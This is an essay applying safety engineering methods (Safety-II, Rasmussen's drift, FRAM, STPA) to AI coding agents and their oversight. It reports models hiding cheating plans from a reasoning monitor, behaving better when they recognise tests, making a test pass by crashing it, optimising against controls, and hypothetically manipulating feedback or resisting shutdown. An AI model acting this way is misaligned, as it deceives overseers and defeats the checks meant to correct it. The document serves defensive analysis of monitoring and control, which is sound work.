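In 2005, David Wheeler, another computer scientist, published a check he called diverse double-compiling. The inspector takes the source code of the suspect compiler and translates it with a second, unrelated compiler. The resulting compiler has different machine code from the suspect but should translate other programs in exactly the same way. The inspector then uses this new compiler to translate the same source code again and compares the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit. If the suspect was faithfully compiled from its source code, and the process involves no randomness, the two files should be identical.

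The second compiler only has to be free of the particular alteration that would spoil the comparison, even if it is untrustworthy in other ways. This condition is much easier to meet than complete independence. A match makes reading the source code worthwhile again, though it doesn't prove that the code is harmless.

Language models have no exact equivalent of source code. Developers write the training program, but the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can read these the way a programmer reads a login program. Developers also cannot easily repeat Wheeler's comparison, because retraining a model with the data in a different order gives different numbers even if nobody has tampered with it.

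### Evidence from AI models

AI researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness." Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so testers can count how often this reasoning mentions a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, reported that such mentions became much more common during an experimental OpenAI training run. They also found that models behaved better when they believed they were being tested.

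The count is not the same as s in the formula, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, or mention its suspicion and carry on as before. The suspicions that newer models voiced in Anthropic's Siren test are hard to interpret for the same reason.

A model's written reasoning can also reveal what it is trying to do, and developers can have a second model monitor that reasoning. In March 2025, OpenAI's researchers reported trying this on a model that cheated in programming tasks. The monitor worked well at first because the model often wrote down its plan to cheat. The researchers then penalized the model in training when the monitor found such a plan. The model learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning, but much of the cheating continued.

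A developer who looked only at the monitor's reports would have thought the training had worked. The penalty depended on what the model wrote, so the model could avoid it by changing only what it wrote. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. A monitor that reports no problems is therefore weaker evidence about Astra than about a model that writes its plans down openly.

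### Hidden by strategy or by selection

Faults can end up hidden even when no system tries to hide anything. The model in OpenAI's experiment may not have decided to hide its plans, though that may be a fair description of some systems.

Littlewood and Strigini describe how this happens in ordinary software. Programmers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures early, so the faults that remain seldom show up. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. As a result, reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. In tests of one command and control system, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold from the 40th failure to the 130th, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

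Suppose a coding agent starts with 100 bad habits. In each round of testing, the testers have a 90% chance of finding each of 90 habits, and a 1% chance of finding each of the other ten. They train away everything they find. After three rounds, they have almost certainly removed all the easy ones, but on average 9.7 of the hard ones are left. The first round finds about 81 habits, and a fourth would probably find none. The remaining habits are hard to find because the testers have removed the easy ones, not because any habit has become better hidden.

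Testing leaves behind the faults that the tests miss. In ordinary software, a fault that hardly ever appears in testing will also hardly ever appear at work, provided that the tests represent real use. If the tests leave out something that happens at work every day, the remaining ten habits could cause trouble every day.

Concealment is a strategy when the system's behaviour depends on whether someone is checking. A fault that survived selection because earlier tests missed it will show up once someone looks in the right place, but a strategic system may also behave well in the new test if it can recognize it. When West Virginia's researchers tested Volkswagen's cars on the road, the driving no longer matched the test curves stored in the software, and the researchers could measure the pollution. Volkswagen's engineers could then respond by improving the detector, whereas a leftover programming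 mistake cannot adapt to a new test.

Training can also turn one kind into the other. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, and the developers keep the versions that score best in tests, they are selecting for models that are good at recognizing tests. This can happen even if the developers don't intend it and the model has no desires. The resulting model would still act strategically, and testers would have to treat it as a strategic system.

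### High-reliability practice and honest signals

Some principles of high-reliability organizations depend more than others on accurate signals. Preoccupation with failure depends on them heavily, because people can only study the near misses they hear about. Counts of precursors have the same weakness. Sensitivity to operations requires instruments that show the real state of the system. Instruments can mislead operators even when nobody is hiding anything, as the valve light did at Three Mile Island.

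Deference to expertise becomes a problem when the best source of information about new code is the agent that just wrote it. If a team lets the agent's answer decide whether the code is safe, it is relying on the system it was supposed to examine.

Reluctance to simplify holds up better, because a statistician, a nurse and a security engineer could each have a different reason to doubt the same clean record. The rule that anyone may halt operations also remains useful, but people need a reason to use it, and they have fewer reasons when a system hides its faults.

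Human organizations also have to deal with concealment, as the false letters about Davis-Besse showed. But airline pilots who report a fault have a strong interest in getting it repaired, because they will be on the aircraft. An AI agent doesn't have that interest unless its training happened to give it a similar one.

### Testing in real conditions

The most direct way to deal with a system that recognizes its tests is to measure it in real use. West Virginia's analyser measured the exhaust itself instead of relying on the car's computer, which had reported no faults. Developers can likewise examine a sample of an agent's real jobs and check the files it changed rather than its account of the changes. If they choose the jobs at random and can recognize misbehaviour, the 3/N rule applies again.

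Regulators moved in this direction with cars. A week after it accused Volkswagen of using defeat devices, EPA announced that it would add screening for them to its testing programme. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method that outsiders can use to look for suspicious changes in a car's behaviour without reading its software. Secret tests are harder for others to repeat and for a manufacturer to challenge. A regulator could publish the method and the range of routes, then pick the route at random on the day of the test.

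For AI agents, the bigger drawback of testing in real conditions is that misbehaviour does real harm. A car that pollutes too much does little damage on one trip to Seattle, but developers can't safely give an agent control of a power grid to find out whether it would misuse it. They will therefore have to test some dangerous opportunities only in simulation before the agent meets them in real use. Developers can narrow the gap between simulation and real use by building tests from copies of actual jobs, with the same clutter and dull instructions, and by giving the agent its first real jobs where mistakes are easy to reverse.

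### Examining internals

Inspecting the code revealed Volkswagen's defeat device, which a test on rollers could hardly have done. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched engine software for the comparison with stored curves. They ran it on 926 versions and found a possible defeat device in 406. This was far faster than testing the cars would have been. In 247 of the 406, they also confirmed that the check changed how the engine recirculated exhaust gas, which affects nitrogen oxide emissions.

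This worked partly because they knew what to look for. They had technical documents that car enthusiasts had passed around, and they had already analyzed one of the devices by hand. Their program was not designed to find a timer like Fiat's. Code inspection could therefore find a known trick but couldn't rule out others.

AI models are harder to inspect. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can now test learned components only from the outside, with methods that give very low confidence. That may now be a little too pessimistic. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent the recognition of tests, and the model then behaved somewhat worse in some tests. This is useful in the same way as the search for stored curves, because it shows developers that part of the good behaviour depended on the model recognising tests. Finding nothing is less reassuring,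 since the model may represent tests in a way nobody has identified.

### Keeping some measures out of training

Developers can also keep some of their measures out of training. After the experiment with the monitor, OpenAI's researchers recommended against strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning. Developers who follow this advice keep a chance of seeing the model's ugly plans, but they have to tolerate them in the reasoning and may not want customers to read it.

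Measures that aren't used in training are especially good at exposing faults that selection has hidden. If training has really fixed the coding agent's bad habits, its results should also improve on tests that weren't used in training. If its results improve only on the tests that were used, the developers have probably just taught it to pass those tests.

Such a measure can still wear out, even if nobody uses it to train a model. Suppose developers test each finished model with it, throw away any model that fails and train another from scratch. The test catches 80% of the models with a serious hidden fault and never fails a sound one. If 10% of training runs produce a faulty model, only about 2% of the models that pass are faulty:

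(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2.2%.

If 90% of training runs produce a faulty model, the same test lets through mostly faulty ones:

(0.90 × 0.20) / (0.90 × 0.20 + 0.10) ≈ 64%.

The final model has the same clean result in both cases, but the developers threw away 8% of models for failing the test in the first case and 72% in the second. A company that reports a clean result should therefore also report how many earlier models failed the same test.

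## Resilience engineering and Safety-II when the adaptive part has its own objectives

Accident-based practice assumes that the adaptive parts of a system are trying to keep it safe. In a hospital or a power plant, those parts are mostly people, who notice when the plan doesn't fit the situation and adapt. Resilience engineering, a branch of safety science that developed in the early 2000s, studies how people adapt, and its researchers generally recommend that managers give them more room to do so. This advice could go badly wrong if the adaptive part is an AI agent that is rewarded for something other than safety.

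### Safety-I and Safety-II

In the health care white paper *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) distinguish two meanings of safety. Under Safety-I, which they consider the usual view, a system is safe if as few things as possible go wrong. Managers look for the fault behind each accident, then remove it or add a barrier. Under Safety-II, a system is safe if as many things as possible go right, so managers should also study ordinary days when nothing goes wrong.

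If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, a Safety-I investigation examines the one failure. Hollnagel and colleagues ask why the other 9,999 attempts succeeded, and answer that people adjust what they do to the conditions they find. For example, when the morning delivery from a hospital's pharmacy is late, a nurse might borrow a dose from the next ward and change the order of her round, though neither step is in the hospital's procedures. All her patients then get their medicine on time.

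Erik Hollnagel, the Danish psychologist who developed Safety-II, calls the job that designers and managers have in mind "work as imagined". The job that pilots or mechanics actually do is "work as done", according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Managers who discover a gap between the two may treat the differences as deviations to correct. According to an article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, this assumes that the imagined version is right, which is a Safety-I view.

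Hollnagel also claims that the same adjustments produce both success and failure. In a lecture, Hollnagel (2017) explained that people can only adjust approximately because time, staff and information are limited. One morning the nurse borrows a dose, as she has done a hundred times before, and doesn't notice that it has a different strength. A ban on borrowing would prevent this error, but it would also delay treatment on all the mornings when borrowing worked.

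### Leveson's and Cooper's criticisms

In *Safety III*, Nancy Leveson (2020) writes that Safety-I, the approach Hollnagel argues against, has little or no resemblance to the past 70 years of safety engineering. Aircraft engineers, for example, analyse hazards long before anything goes wrong. The Safety-II white paper also lists her control-based accident model, STAMP, with the Swiss cheese model as a method for reasoning backwards from harm to its causes, although she designed STAMP partly to avoid explaining accidents as chains of failures.

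Leveson seems right about aerospace. But Hollnagel and colleagues were writing about hospitals, which had borrowed simple root-cause methods from other industries around 2000. Safety-I describes a hospital's incident committee better than it describes an aircraft design office.

In *The Emperor has no clothes* (2022), the safety consultant Dominic Cooper criticizes Safety-II as a way of preventing workplace injuries. He describes how resilience engineering was supposed to supplement and improve traditional injury prevention, and how a flood of papers and related programmes then reached practitioners. As his title suggests, he thinks there is less to Safety-II than its popularity implies. If a method is meant to make work safer, there should eventually be evidence that it reduces injuries, as well as evidence that people find it a helpful way to think.

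Hollnagel has said that the two views of safety are complementary, and the white paper expects many existing methods to stay in use. This is a good reply to the fear that Safety-II would abolish accident investigation, but it doesn't answer Leveson's point about history or give Cooper evidence of a lower injury rate. Hollnagel and colleagues fairly complain that under Safety-I, a perfectly safe organization has no accidents to count and so can't easily prove that its efforts worked. Safety-II has much the same difficulty, since an organization that already succeeds 9,999 times in 10,000 has little room to show improvement.

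### Running out of capacity

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University and another founder of the field, is more specific about what adaptation requires. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), he calls a system brittle if its performance collapses when events exceed what it can handle. Graceful extensibility is the opposite, the ability to extend capacity in response to surprise. An emergency department has it if staff can reorganize their work after a train crash and still treat the most urgent patients.

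Stretching takes spare capacity, and Woods wants organizations to measure how much they have left. Suppose a pharmacist can check 50 prescriptions in an eight-hour day, and λ prescriptions arrive per day at random times. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from arrival to completed check is

1 / (50 − λ) working days.

This is 48 minutes with 40 prescriptions a day, 96 minutes with 45, and a full working day with 49. A manager who saw the pharmacist coping well with 45 might wrongly think that four more would hardly matter.

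In *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, Woods and Branlat describe three ways adaptation breaks down. One is decompensation, in which a system uses up its capacity to respond while the trouble keeps growing. For example, a fire commander might send every crew to the first burning building and have nobody left when the fire reaches the second. Another is that organizations get stuck in outdated behaviour because they rely too heavily on what worked before. Woods's example is the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003 after managers under pressure to keep flying discounted signs that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits.

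The remaining pattern, working at cross-purposes, most closely resembles the case of an AI agent with its own objective. Each group does what is sensible for itself but makes things worse for the whole. For example, a hospital ward that keeps a bed free for its own emergencies leaves a patient waiting in a corridor downstairs. Woods recommends better coordination between the groups. He describes them as undermining goals that they all recognize, so a ward manager who learns about the waiting patient has a reason to give up the bed, but an agent rewarded only for the ward's results does not, however well informed it is.

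In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) expects the consequences of misbehaviour to grow as people give AI agents more authority. He repeats the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, whose actions would be right if the world matched their model of it, when it does not. He also cites a new analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, which found that automated systems can overrule a crew's attempts to recover and can hide the misbehaviour of other automated systems.

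These are serious problems, but they come from a mismatch between the machine's model and the world, or between the machine and the crew. OpenAI's racing boat had no such mismatch to correct, because it had learned quite accurately where the points were.

### Rasmussen's drift towards the boundary

Safety science considered self-interested operators decades before AI agents were a practical concern. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) described an organization full of people who optimize. Jens Rasmussen was a Danish engineer who began by designing control systems for hazardous plants and later also studied managers and legislators.

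Rasmussen pictures work as a space with three boundaries: the cost at which the company fails, the workload at which the staff can't cope, and the limit of acceptable performance, beyond which accidents happen. Inside this space people have many ways to do the job, and they choose among them by what he calls an "adaptive search", guided by things like effort, cost and the pleasure of trying something new. Their small experiments look random, like the movements of molecules in a gas. But workers keep finding ways to save effort and managers keep pressing them to save money, so on average the work moves away from the cost and workload boundaries and towards accidents.

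The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, after leaving with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. Rasmussen's diagram of the causes includes the company's transfer of the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth was different and the crew had to change their docking procedure. It also includes time pressure, excess passengers and overloaded trucks, for which other people were responsible. Each was trying to save money or time in one part of the business, and none could easily see how little safety margin the others had left.

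Backup safeguards can make this drift harder to notice. When one of several defences lapses, nothing visible happens, so nobody has an immediate reason to restore it. Rasmussen concludes that layered defences are likely to decay wherever pressure to cut costs dominates. He applies this to Chernobyl as well, and argues that such accidents are not coincidences of independent failures. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* later reproduced the drift in a computer simulation. The forces he described are therefore enough to produce the drift, but the simulation does not show how often they do in real companies.

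Rasmussen was sceptical of some common remedies. If engineers widen the safety margin, people may adapt and use it up, as drivers may do when they get better brakes. Safety campaigns counteract this, but only while they continue. He thought the most promising approach was to identify the boundary of safe operation, make it visible to the people doing the work, and let them learn to cope near it.

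### Drift past a control and search against it

The workers Rasmussen describes mostly look for easier and cheaper ways to do the job, and they cross a safety limit when that search takes them past it. An optimizing system can also choose actions because the safety control fails to catch them.

In a hypothetical warehouse, forklift trucks must stay below 10 km/h, and the only speed camera is at the loading gate. The drivers are under pressure to move more goods.

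| | Speed at the camera | Speed elsewhere | What the camera suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 km/h | 10 km/h | The trucks are keeping to the limit |
| After drift | 14 km/h | 14 km/h | The trucks are speeding |
| After search against the camera | 10 km/h | 14 km/h | The trucks are keeping to the limit |

The camera detects drift because drifting drivers speed up everywhere, but it misses drivers who have searched for a way around it and slow down only within its view. The warehouse could tell the two apart by moving the camera without notice. If the drivers have drifted, the new reading will be close to the old one. If they have been slowing down for the camera, the reading will jump from 10 to 14 and probably fall again once they learn its new location.

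Human drivers often slow down only for roadside cameras, and Volkswagen's engineers did something similar when they designed cars to reduce emissions during tests. People can search for loopholes as well as drift into unsafe practice, so the distinction between drift and search does not separate people from machines.

Whether drivers have drifted into speeding or are hiding it from the camera affects which remedies work. Relaxing the delivery schedule helps in both cases, because drivers no longer gain anything by speeding. Heavier fines at the gate might slow drivers who have drifted, but a driver who already brakes for the camera will just brake more carefully.

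Rasmussen's advice to make the boundary visible also depends on what the operator wants. If the warehouse paints a line where trucks begin to tip over on the bend, human drivers will use it because they could be hurt if their truck tips over. Suppose an automated truck earns a point for each delivery and loses points when the camera records it speeding. Crossing the line doesn't affect its score unless it tips over. The truck will learn where the camera is instead, and making the camera more visible would speed this up. Its developers could deduct points for approaching the tipping speed anywhere in the warehouse, provided they can measure its speed throughout.

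### FRAM applied to an AI coding agent

Hollnagel also developed the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which traces how ordinary variations in work can combine into an accident. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied FRAM and two methods based on control theory to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that built it. They asked whether people could lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time, even if every control worked as designed. The company was a generic one they invented from public documents, so their results don't describe Anthropic or OpenAI specifically.

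Their FRAM model has six functions:

- A developer gives the agent a task, approves some of its actions and submits the finished code.
- The agent writes and runs code.
- Automatic tests and a human reviewer decide whether the code enters the company's shared codebase.
- A monitoring system and human analysts examine what the agent did.
- An engineering team supplies computers, network access and logging.
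- Managers and safety staff set the policies, including the agent's permissions, the review requirements and the thresholds for alerts.

FRAM then traces how the output of one function affects another. For example, the monitor's risk score should help the reviewer decide whether to accept the code. But the monitor works after the agent has finished, so the score may arrive when the code is already in use. Nothing has to break for this to happen. The analysts ask what happens if several functions vary at once, each within normally accepted limits. Carlucci and colleagues found four patterns.

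Correlated control drift occurs when the same pressure weakens several controls at once. Under pressure to work faster, managers grant a few more exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to find anything and leave the review rules unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all weaken the controls. If the developer's approval, the sandbox, the review and the monitor each independently miss 10% of dangerous changes, all four miss one in 10,000. If each rate doubles to 20%, all four miss 16 in 10,000, which is sixteen times as many.

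In a model swap, the company replaces the agent's model overnight, but the monitor is still tuned for the old one. Unlike drift, which people have months to notice, a swap takes effect at once. A monitor that caught 90% of the old model's dangerous changes might catch only 60% of the new model's, and its dashboard would look the same.

Codebase saturation is slower. The agent reads the existing code before it writes more, and some of that code is its own. If the agent replaces a hypothetical 5% of the codebase each month, chosen at random, it will have written about 46% of it after a year and 71% after two. The codebase includes tests and documentation, so any systematic bias in the agent's work gradually becomes part of the standard people use to judge that work.

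In the last pattern, the agent submits its code with an explanation that anchors the review. The reviewer reads the explanation before or alongside the code, then tends to check whether the code does what the explanation says and is less likely to ask what else the code does. Giving reviewers more time would not solve this, because a careful reviewer has also read the explanation. A company could ask reviewers to write down what they think the code does before they see the explanation, though this would make reviews slower.

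### What the FRAM analysis leaves out

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled work as imagined, although FRAM is a method for studying work as done, which normally means watching people do it. They had only published descriptions to work from, and they haven't confirmed that any of the patterns occurs at a real company. They also note that they used a language model to suggest candidate patterns, which may have influenced what they considered. They discarded two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the controls they had assumed and the other because it turned out to be ordinary software quality management.

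FRAM normally assumes that the performance of technology varies little. An analysis of AI agents has to drop this assumption, because an agent's performance varies about as much as a person's. The agent also works at machine speed and without a person's accountability to colleagues.

More importantly, they acknowledge that FRAM assumes variation comes from people and systems doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately optimizes against the controls. A company could have all four patterns even with a well-meaning model, which is a good reason to take them seriously.

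But the patterns may look different if training rewards the agent for getting its code accepted. Training will then favour explanations that persuade reviewers over ones that make them hesitate, regardless of accuracy. The agent will also do better if it asks for an exception whenever one would help, so exceptions may accumulate faster than with human programmers, who get tired of asking. And if its score depends on tests it wrote itself, it will score higher with easy tests than with demanding ones. In all three cases, the agent gains from a weakness that ordinary work would create slowly.

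A model swap is different because the old agent gains nothing from being replaced. The danger is mostly that the new model starts searching for loopholes in controls that nobody has yet tested on it.

### How much freedom to adapt

The case for giving operators more freedom starts from the fact that no procedure covers every situation. Operators can see what is happening and adjust, and most of their adjustments help because they want the work to succeed. Hollnagel and colleagues therefore describe people as a resource for flexibility, in contrast to Safety-I, in which they say people are viewed mainly as a hazard.

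An AI agent also runs into situations that its instructions don't cover, and it can adjust to them very quickly. Whether this helps depends on what the agent has learned to pursue. When a test fails, a conscientious programmer repairs the code, but the hospital's agent crashed the test because a crash also counted as a pass. Both adapted successfully to a difficult situation, and a manager who looked only at the score would have concluded that things were going right.

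Rasmussen shows that people also have their own objectives, and the North Sea operators who broke rules to work faster were not especially devoted to safety. But like airline pilots, they would have been among the first to suffer from an accident. They also knew the purpose of the job, had colleagues who could see them, and could try only a limited number of shortcuts in a shift. An agent rewarded on a proxy, a measure that stands in for what its developers want, has such restraints only to the extent that training or its surroundings supply them.

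A small difference in how often adjustments help can change whether they should be allowed. Suppose each helpful adjustment saves one hour of work and each harmful one adds 200. If a nurse makes 1,000 adjustments and 999 of them help, her hospital saves 999 hours and loses 200, so it should leave her free to adapt. If only 990 of an agent's 1,000 adjustments help, the hospital saves 990 hours and loses 2,000, so it shouldn't give the agent the same freedom, even though 99% of its adjustments help.

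Defenders of resilience engineering could reply that this calculation treats agents as worse than they are. A language model learns from much more than a single score, and many of its adjustments are as cooperative as the nurse's. In Anthropic's Siren test, models reached outside their sandboxes less often when they had a way to report the faults they found. An agent forbidden to depart from its instructions would also be like Wiener's literal-minded machine, which keeps following a wrong instruction because nobody has told it to stop.

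This is a good argument for letting agents adapt where mistakes are easy to reverse. If the hospital could reverse each harmful adjustment in 20 hours, the agent's 1,000 adjustments would save 990 hours and require only 200 hours of repairs. The hospital could reasonably let the agent reorganize a draft timetable freely but require permission for any change to a drug pump. Requiring permission is less suitable for the nurse, who may have to decide about a patient before anyone can give it.

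### Using resilience engineering on AI agents

The advice to watch normal work is, if anything, more useful with an optimizing system than with people. Loopholes that score well are counted as successes, which ordinary accident investigations don't examine. Suppose an agent completes 9,999 of 10,000 jobs, and 1% of the completed ones, about 100, only appear to be done properly. An investigation of failures would cover only the one failed job and find none of these. By the 3/N rule, a random sample of 300 completed jobs would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

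Spare capacity also matters here, especially for the people who review and monitor the agent. Carlucci and colleagues cite an Anthropic document that describes human review of roughly thirty summaries of agent activity a week. If a new model produced 60 cases a week that needed review, the staff would have to fall behind, hurry or examine fewer cases. Unlike an emergency department, which can't stop patients from arriving, a company can make an agent wait. It could cap the amount of code the agent submits at what reviewers can check on a bad day, and lower the cap when people are ill. Extra copies of the agent would be poor reviewers because they would share its blind spots.

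Companies also need to track whether their controls still match what the agent can do. Carlucci and colleagues recommend measuring, among other things, how much of the agent's activity the monitor covers, how quickly alerts are acted on, how much agent-written code each reviewer handles, and the number and age of open exceptions. They suggest publishing only summaries and giving the details to an auditor in confidence, because some of these figures could help an attacker.

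Woods describes companies running critical online services that accept small failures, even at important times, because they learn from these failures how well people detect and contain trouble. An AI company could similarly plant known errors in the code that people review, using a test copy of its codebase. If reviewers catch 90 of 100 planted errors in one quarter and 85 in the next, the difference could easily be chance. A fall to 75 would be hard to explain by chance, and the company should find out whether reviewers are overworked or have started to trust the agent too much. It should repeat the exercise whenever it changes the model, since reviewers who are used to the old model's mistakes may not recognize the new one's.

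Planted errors measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of errors that somebody thought to plant. An agent that was rewarded in training for getting its code accepted will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss, so the company should also plant copies of real errors that earlier reviews let through.

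## Treating safety and security as one control problem

Besides FRAM, Carlucci and colleagues applied two methods based on Nancy Leveson's work, which provides the best argument for extending accident theory to AI agents instead of replacing it. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A safe system stays within certain limits, and an accident happens when nothing enforces those limits, whether because of a broken part, an oversight in the design or an intruder. If she is right, engineers can start protecting a system before deciding whether an agent that games its tests is more like a faulty component or an attacker.

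### Accidents without a failed component

Leveson's accident model is called STAMP, for System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) illustrates it with the Mars Polar Lander. The lander's software had to shut off the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, which was normal, but the software's requirements didn't mention it. The software began reading the sensors early to spread out its workload. It treated the false signal as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface, even though the legs, sensors and software had all worked as designed.

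STAMP also allows for parts that pursue their own objectives. Leveson and Thomas point out that if every airline chose its own best times and routes, too many aircraft would try to land at Heathrow at five o'clock. Air traffic control keeps the aircraft apart by limiting what each airline may do, without requiring the airlines to stop optimizing.

Much of the criticism of accident-based practice therefore applies to older methods and not to STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard analysis built on STAMP. STPA considers the worst case instead of multiplying failure rates, so it doesn't assume that safeguards fail independently. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to record a dangerous command even if a backup should make it harmless. They also warn that a command shown in the diagram may not be followed.

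### A stop command that arrives too late

Suppose a hospital has 120 drug pumps and revises its dosing rules. An AI agent sends the new settings to six pumps a minute, while a pharmacist watches a log and can stop the agent. An STPA analysis of this system would have four steps.

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss here is an injured patient. The hazard is a pump that is ready to run with the wrong setting for its patient. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint, which is that every pump must have the right setting before it runs.

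2. They draw the control structure. The pharmacist is at the top, the agent is below her and the pumps are at the bottom. Commands go down and feedback comes up. Each controller also has a process model, meaning its beliefs about whatever it controls.

3. They ask how each command could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four kinds of unsafe control action and consider the list provably complete.

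| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The agent sends wrong settings and the pharmacist lets it continue |
| Giving it when it creates a hazard | She stops a correct update halfway, so 60 pumps still follow the old rules |
| Giving it too early, too late or out of order | She stops the agent after it has changed every pump |
| Ending it too soon or continuing it too long | She pauses the agent to correct its instructions, but lets it resume before she has finished |

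The last kind applies only to commands that continue for some time, such as a pause.

4. They look for scenarios that explain each unsafe action. For the late stop, suppose the log reaches the pharmacist after eight minutes, she needs two minutes to notice the error and nine to get a doctor's approval, and the command takes one minute to work. The agent changes

6 × (8 + 2 + 9 + 1) = 120 pumps

before it stops, which is all of them. Nobody was careless and nothing broke.

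By the same calculation, the hospital could limit the damage to 12 pumps by cutting the total delay to two minutes or slowing the agent to one pump every 100 seconds. It could also hold each new setting for 20 minutes before it takes effect. Carlucci and colleagues derive a similar constraint for AI companies. If an agent works faster than its overseers can detect and stop a problem, the company should slow it down or hold back its output.

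Leveson and Thomas introduce attackers only in the fourth step, where analysts also ask whether an adversary could cause each problem on purpose, for instance by forging the log or blocking the stop command.

### Starting from the loss

The security version of the method is called STPA-Sec. Young and Leveson (2014), in *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory*, make the case for it. Their argument has roughly four premises:

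- People care about losses, whatever causes them. A nuclear plant should produce power without releasing radioactivity, and a release does the same harm whether it begins with a corroded pipe or a saboteur.
- Accidents and attacks often work through the same unsafe action. A pilot who fires on a friendly aircraft usually believes that it is an enemy. He may have lost a signal, or someone may have deceived him.
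- The same constraints therefore prevent both. If pilots must confirm a target in a way that neither a lost signal nor a false one can defeat, it matters less which of the two occurred.
- Designers have more control over their own system than over its attackers, whose intentions they may never know. Young and Leveson also think that a system probably has far fewer vulnerabilities than threats.

Young and Leveson conclude that an analyst should begin with a short list of unacceptable losses and work down to the actions that could cause them. The analyst still considers attackers and their intent, but only after understanding what an attacker could disrupt. They object to listing attackers first because defences built against the wrong attacker may do little against the others.

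The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is true of constraints but less so of the mechanisms that enforce them. When Alice sends Bob a message, the constraint is that he must not accept an altered version, whether the change came from noise on the line or from an attacker, Eve. A checksum can enforce this against noise, but enforcing it against Eve requires a secret key. An analyst can therefore identify the constraint without considering Eve, but has to consider what she can do when choosing the mechanism.

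Young and Leveson give no count to support their claim about vulnerabilities and threats, and a search may find vulnerabilities that nobody has listed. In 2014, analysts were only starting to apply STPA-Sec to computer security, and a comparison with real attack teams was still under way. Leveson and Thomas say that in comparisons with older hazard analyses, STPA found every scenario the others did and many more. This is encouraging, but the claim comes from the method's own developers.

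*SAFE and Secure* describes another hazard analysis that separates causes from effects, as Leveson's group does. It combines a security model of adversaries with the fault categories of safety engineering. Analysts record an error's immediate effect on a component separately from its cause.

### Unnamed controllers at AI companies

Carlucci and colleagues used STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which looks for missing controllers, duties and feedback in a description of how an organization should run a system. AI companies don't publish such a description, so the researchers wrote one for their generic company from safety frameworks, system cards and laws. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies.

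Four duties had no named owner: maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources a model may use, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls, and reporting incidents to the regulator. California law requires the risk assessment, with quarterly summaries, and gives companies 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The published documents described sandboxes and limits on an agent's commands in some detail, but didn't identify who writes the rules that these controls enforce. A sandbox that works as designed can still allow too much if nobody has revised its rules since the last model.

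Carlucci and colleagues also found that a named official could expand deployment, by letting staff use a model before its full audit, but that no named official could reduce it. This contrast may be a little overstated, because they also list the same official as able to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment in general. The clearer gap is that nobody is named as responsible for withdrawing a model already in use. They stress that their findings cover only the public record, and that companies may well have assigned these duties to people they don't disclose. OpenAI, for instance, says it pauses training when it needs to, so somebody there must be able to order a pause.

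The documents that gave a delay between the end of an agent's session and human review put it at about 30 minutes. That may be quick enough for short tasks, but some agents work for hours. If an agent makes a harmful change ten minutes into an eight-hour session, a reviewer may first see it more than eight hours later. Some companies also use automatic filters that block risky actions immediately, at least in the most autonomous uses.

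For the STPA part, Carlucci and colleagues drew three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer below it, and an AI agent below the engineer. The agent is a controller because it changes the company's code. One unsafe action they discuss is the safety team's stop command arriving after the agent has produced something harmful. The team may have seen the problem in time but needed approval, or the warning may have waited in a queue. In other cases, automated systems had already picked up the agent's output, so stopping the agent didn't undo the harm.

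A language model generated about 250 such scenarios, and another copy of it grouped them into 35 general types. Several would be familiar to a security engineer, such as false or fabricated feedback and an agent that can't be shut down unless it cooperates. Carlucci and colleagues link fabricated feedback to stop commands that nobody gives but not to those that come too late, although a false report could easily cause a delay too. They call the list a set of candidates and accept that other analysts would produce a different one. As with FRAM, they had no operational data to check it against.

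### A weaker controller and a stronger process

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, consider the case that most worries AI researchers, in which the system may be more capable than the person controlling it. They ask how an advanced AI could make the controller, the process or the connections between them inadequate. They point out that a chief executive already controls an organization that knows and can do far more than any individual. Safety engineers have used STPA on such organizations.

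Some of their scenarios involve an AI with objectives that its controllers don't know about. The AI might behave well in tests and pursue those objectives later, or manipulate the feedback its controllers receive. Other scenarios don't involve hidden objectives. A company may know that it should shut a system down but depend on it too much to do so. A government may relax its rules after a period that was quiet only by luck. In another scenario, the AI rightly ignores a command because obeying would create a hazard.

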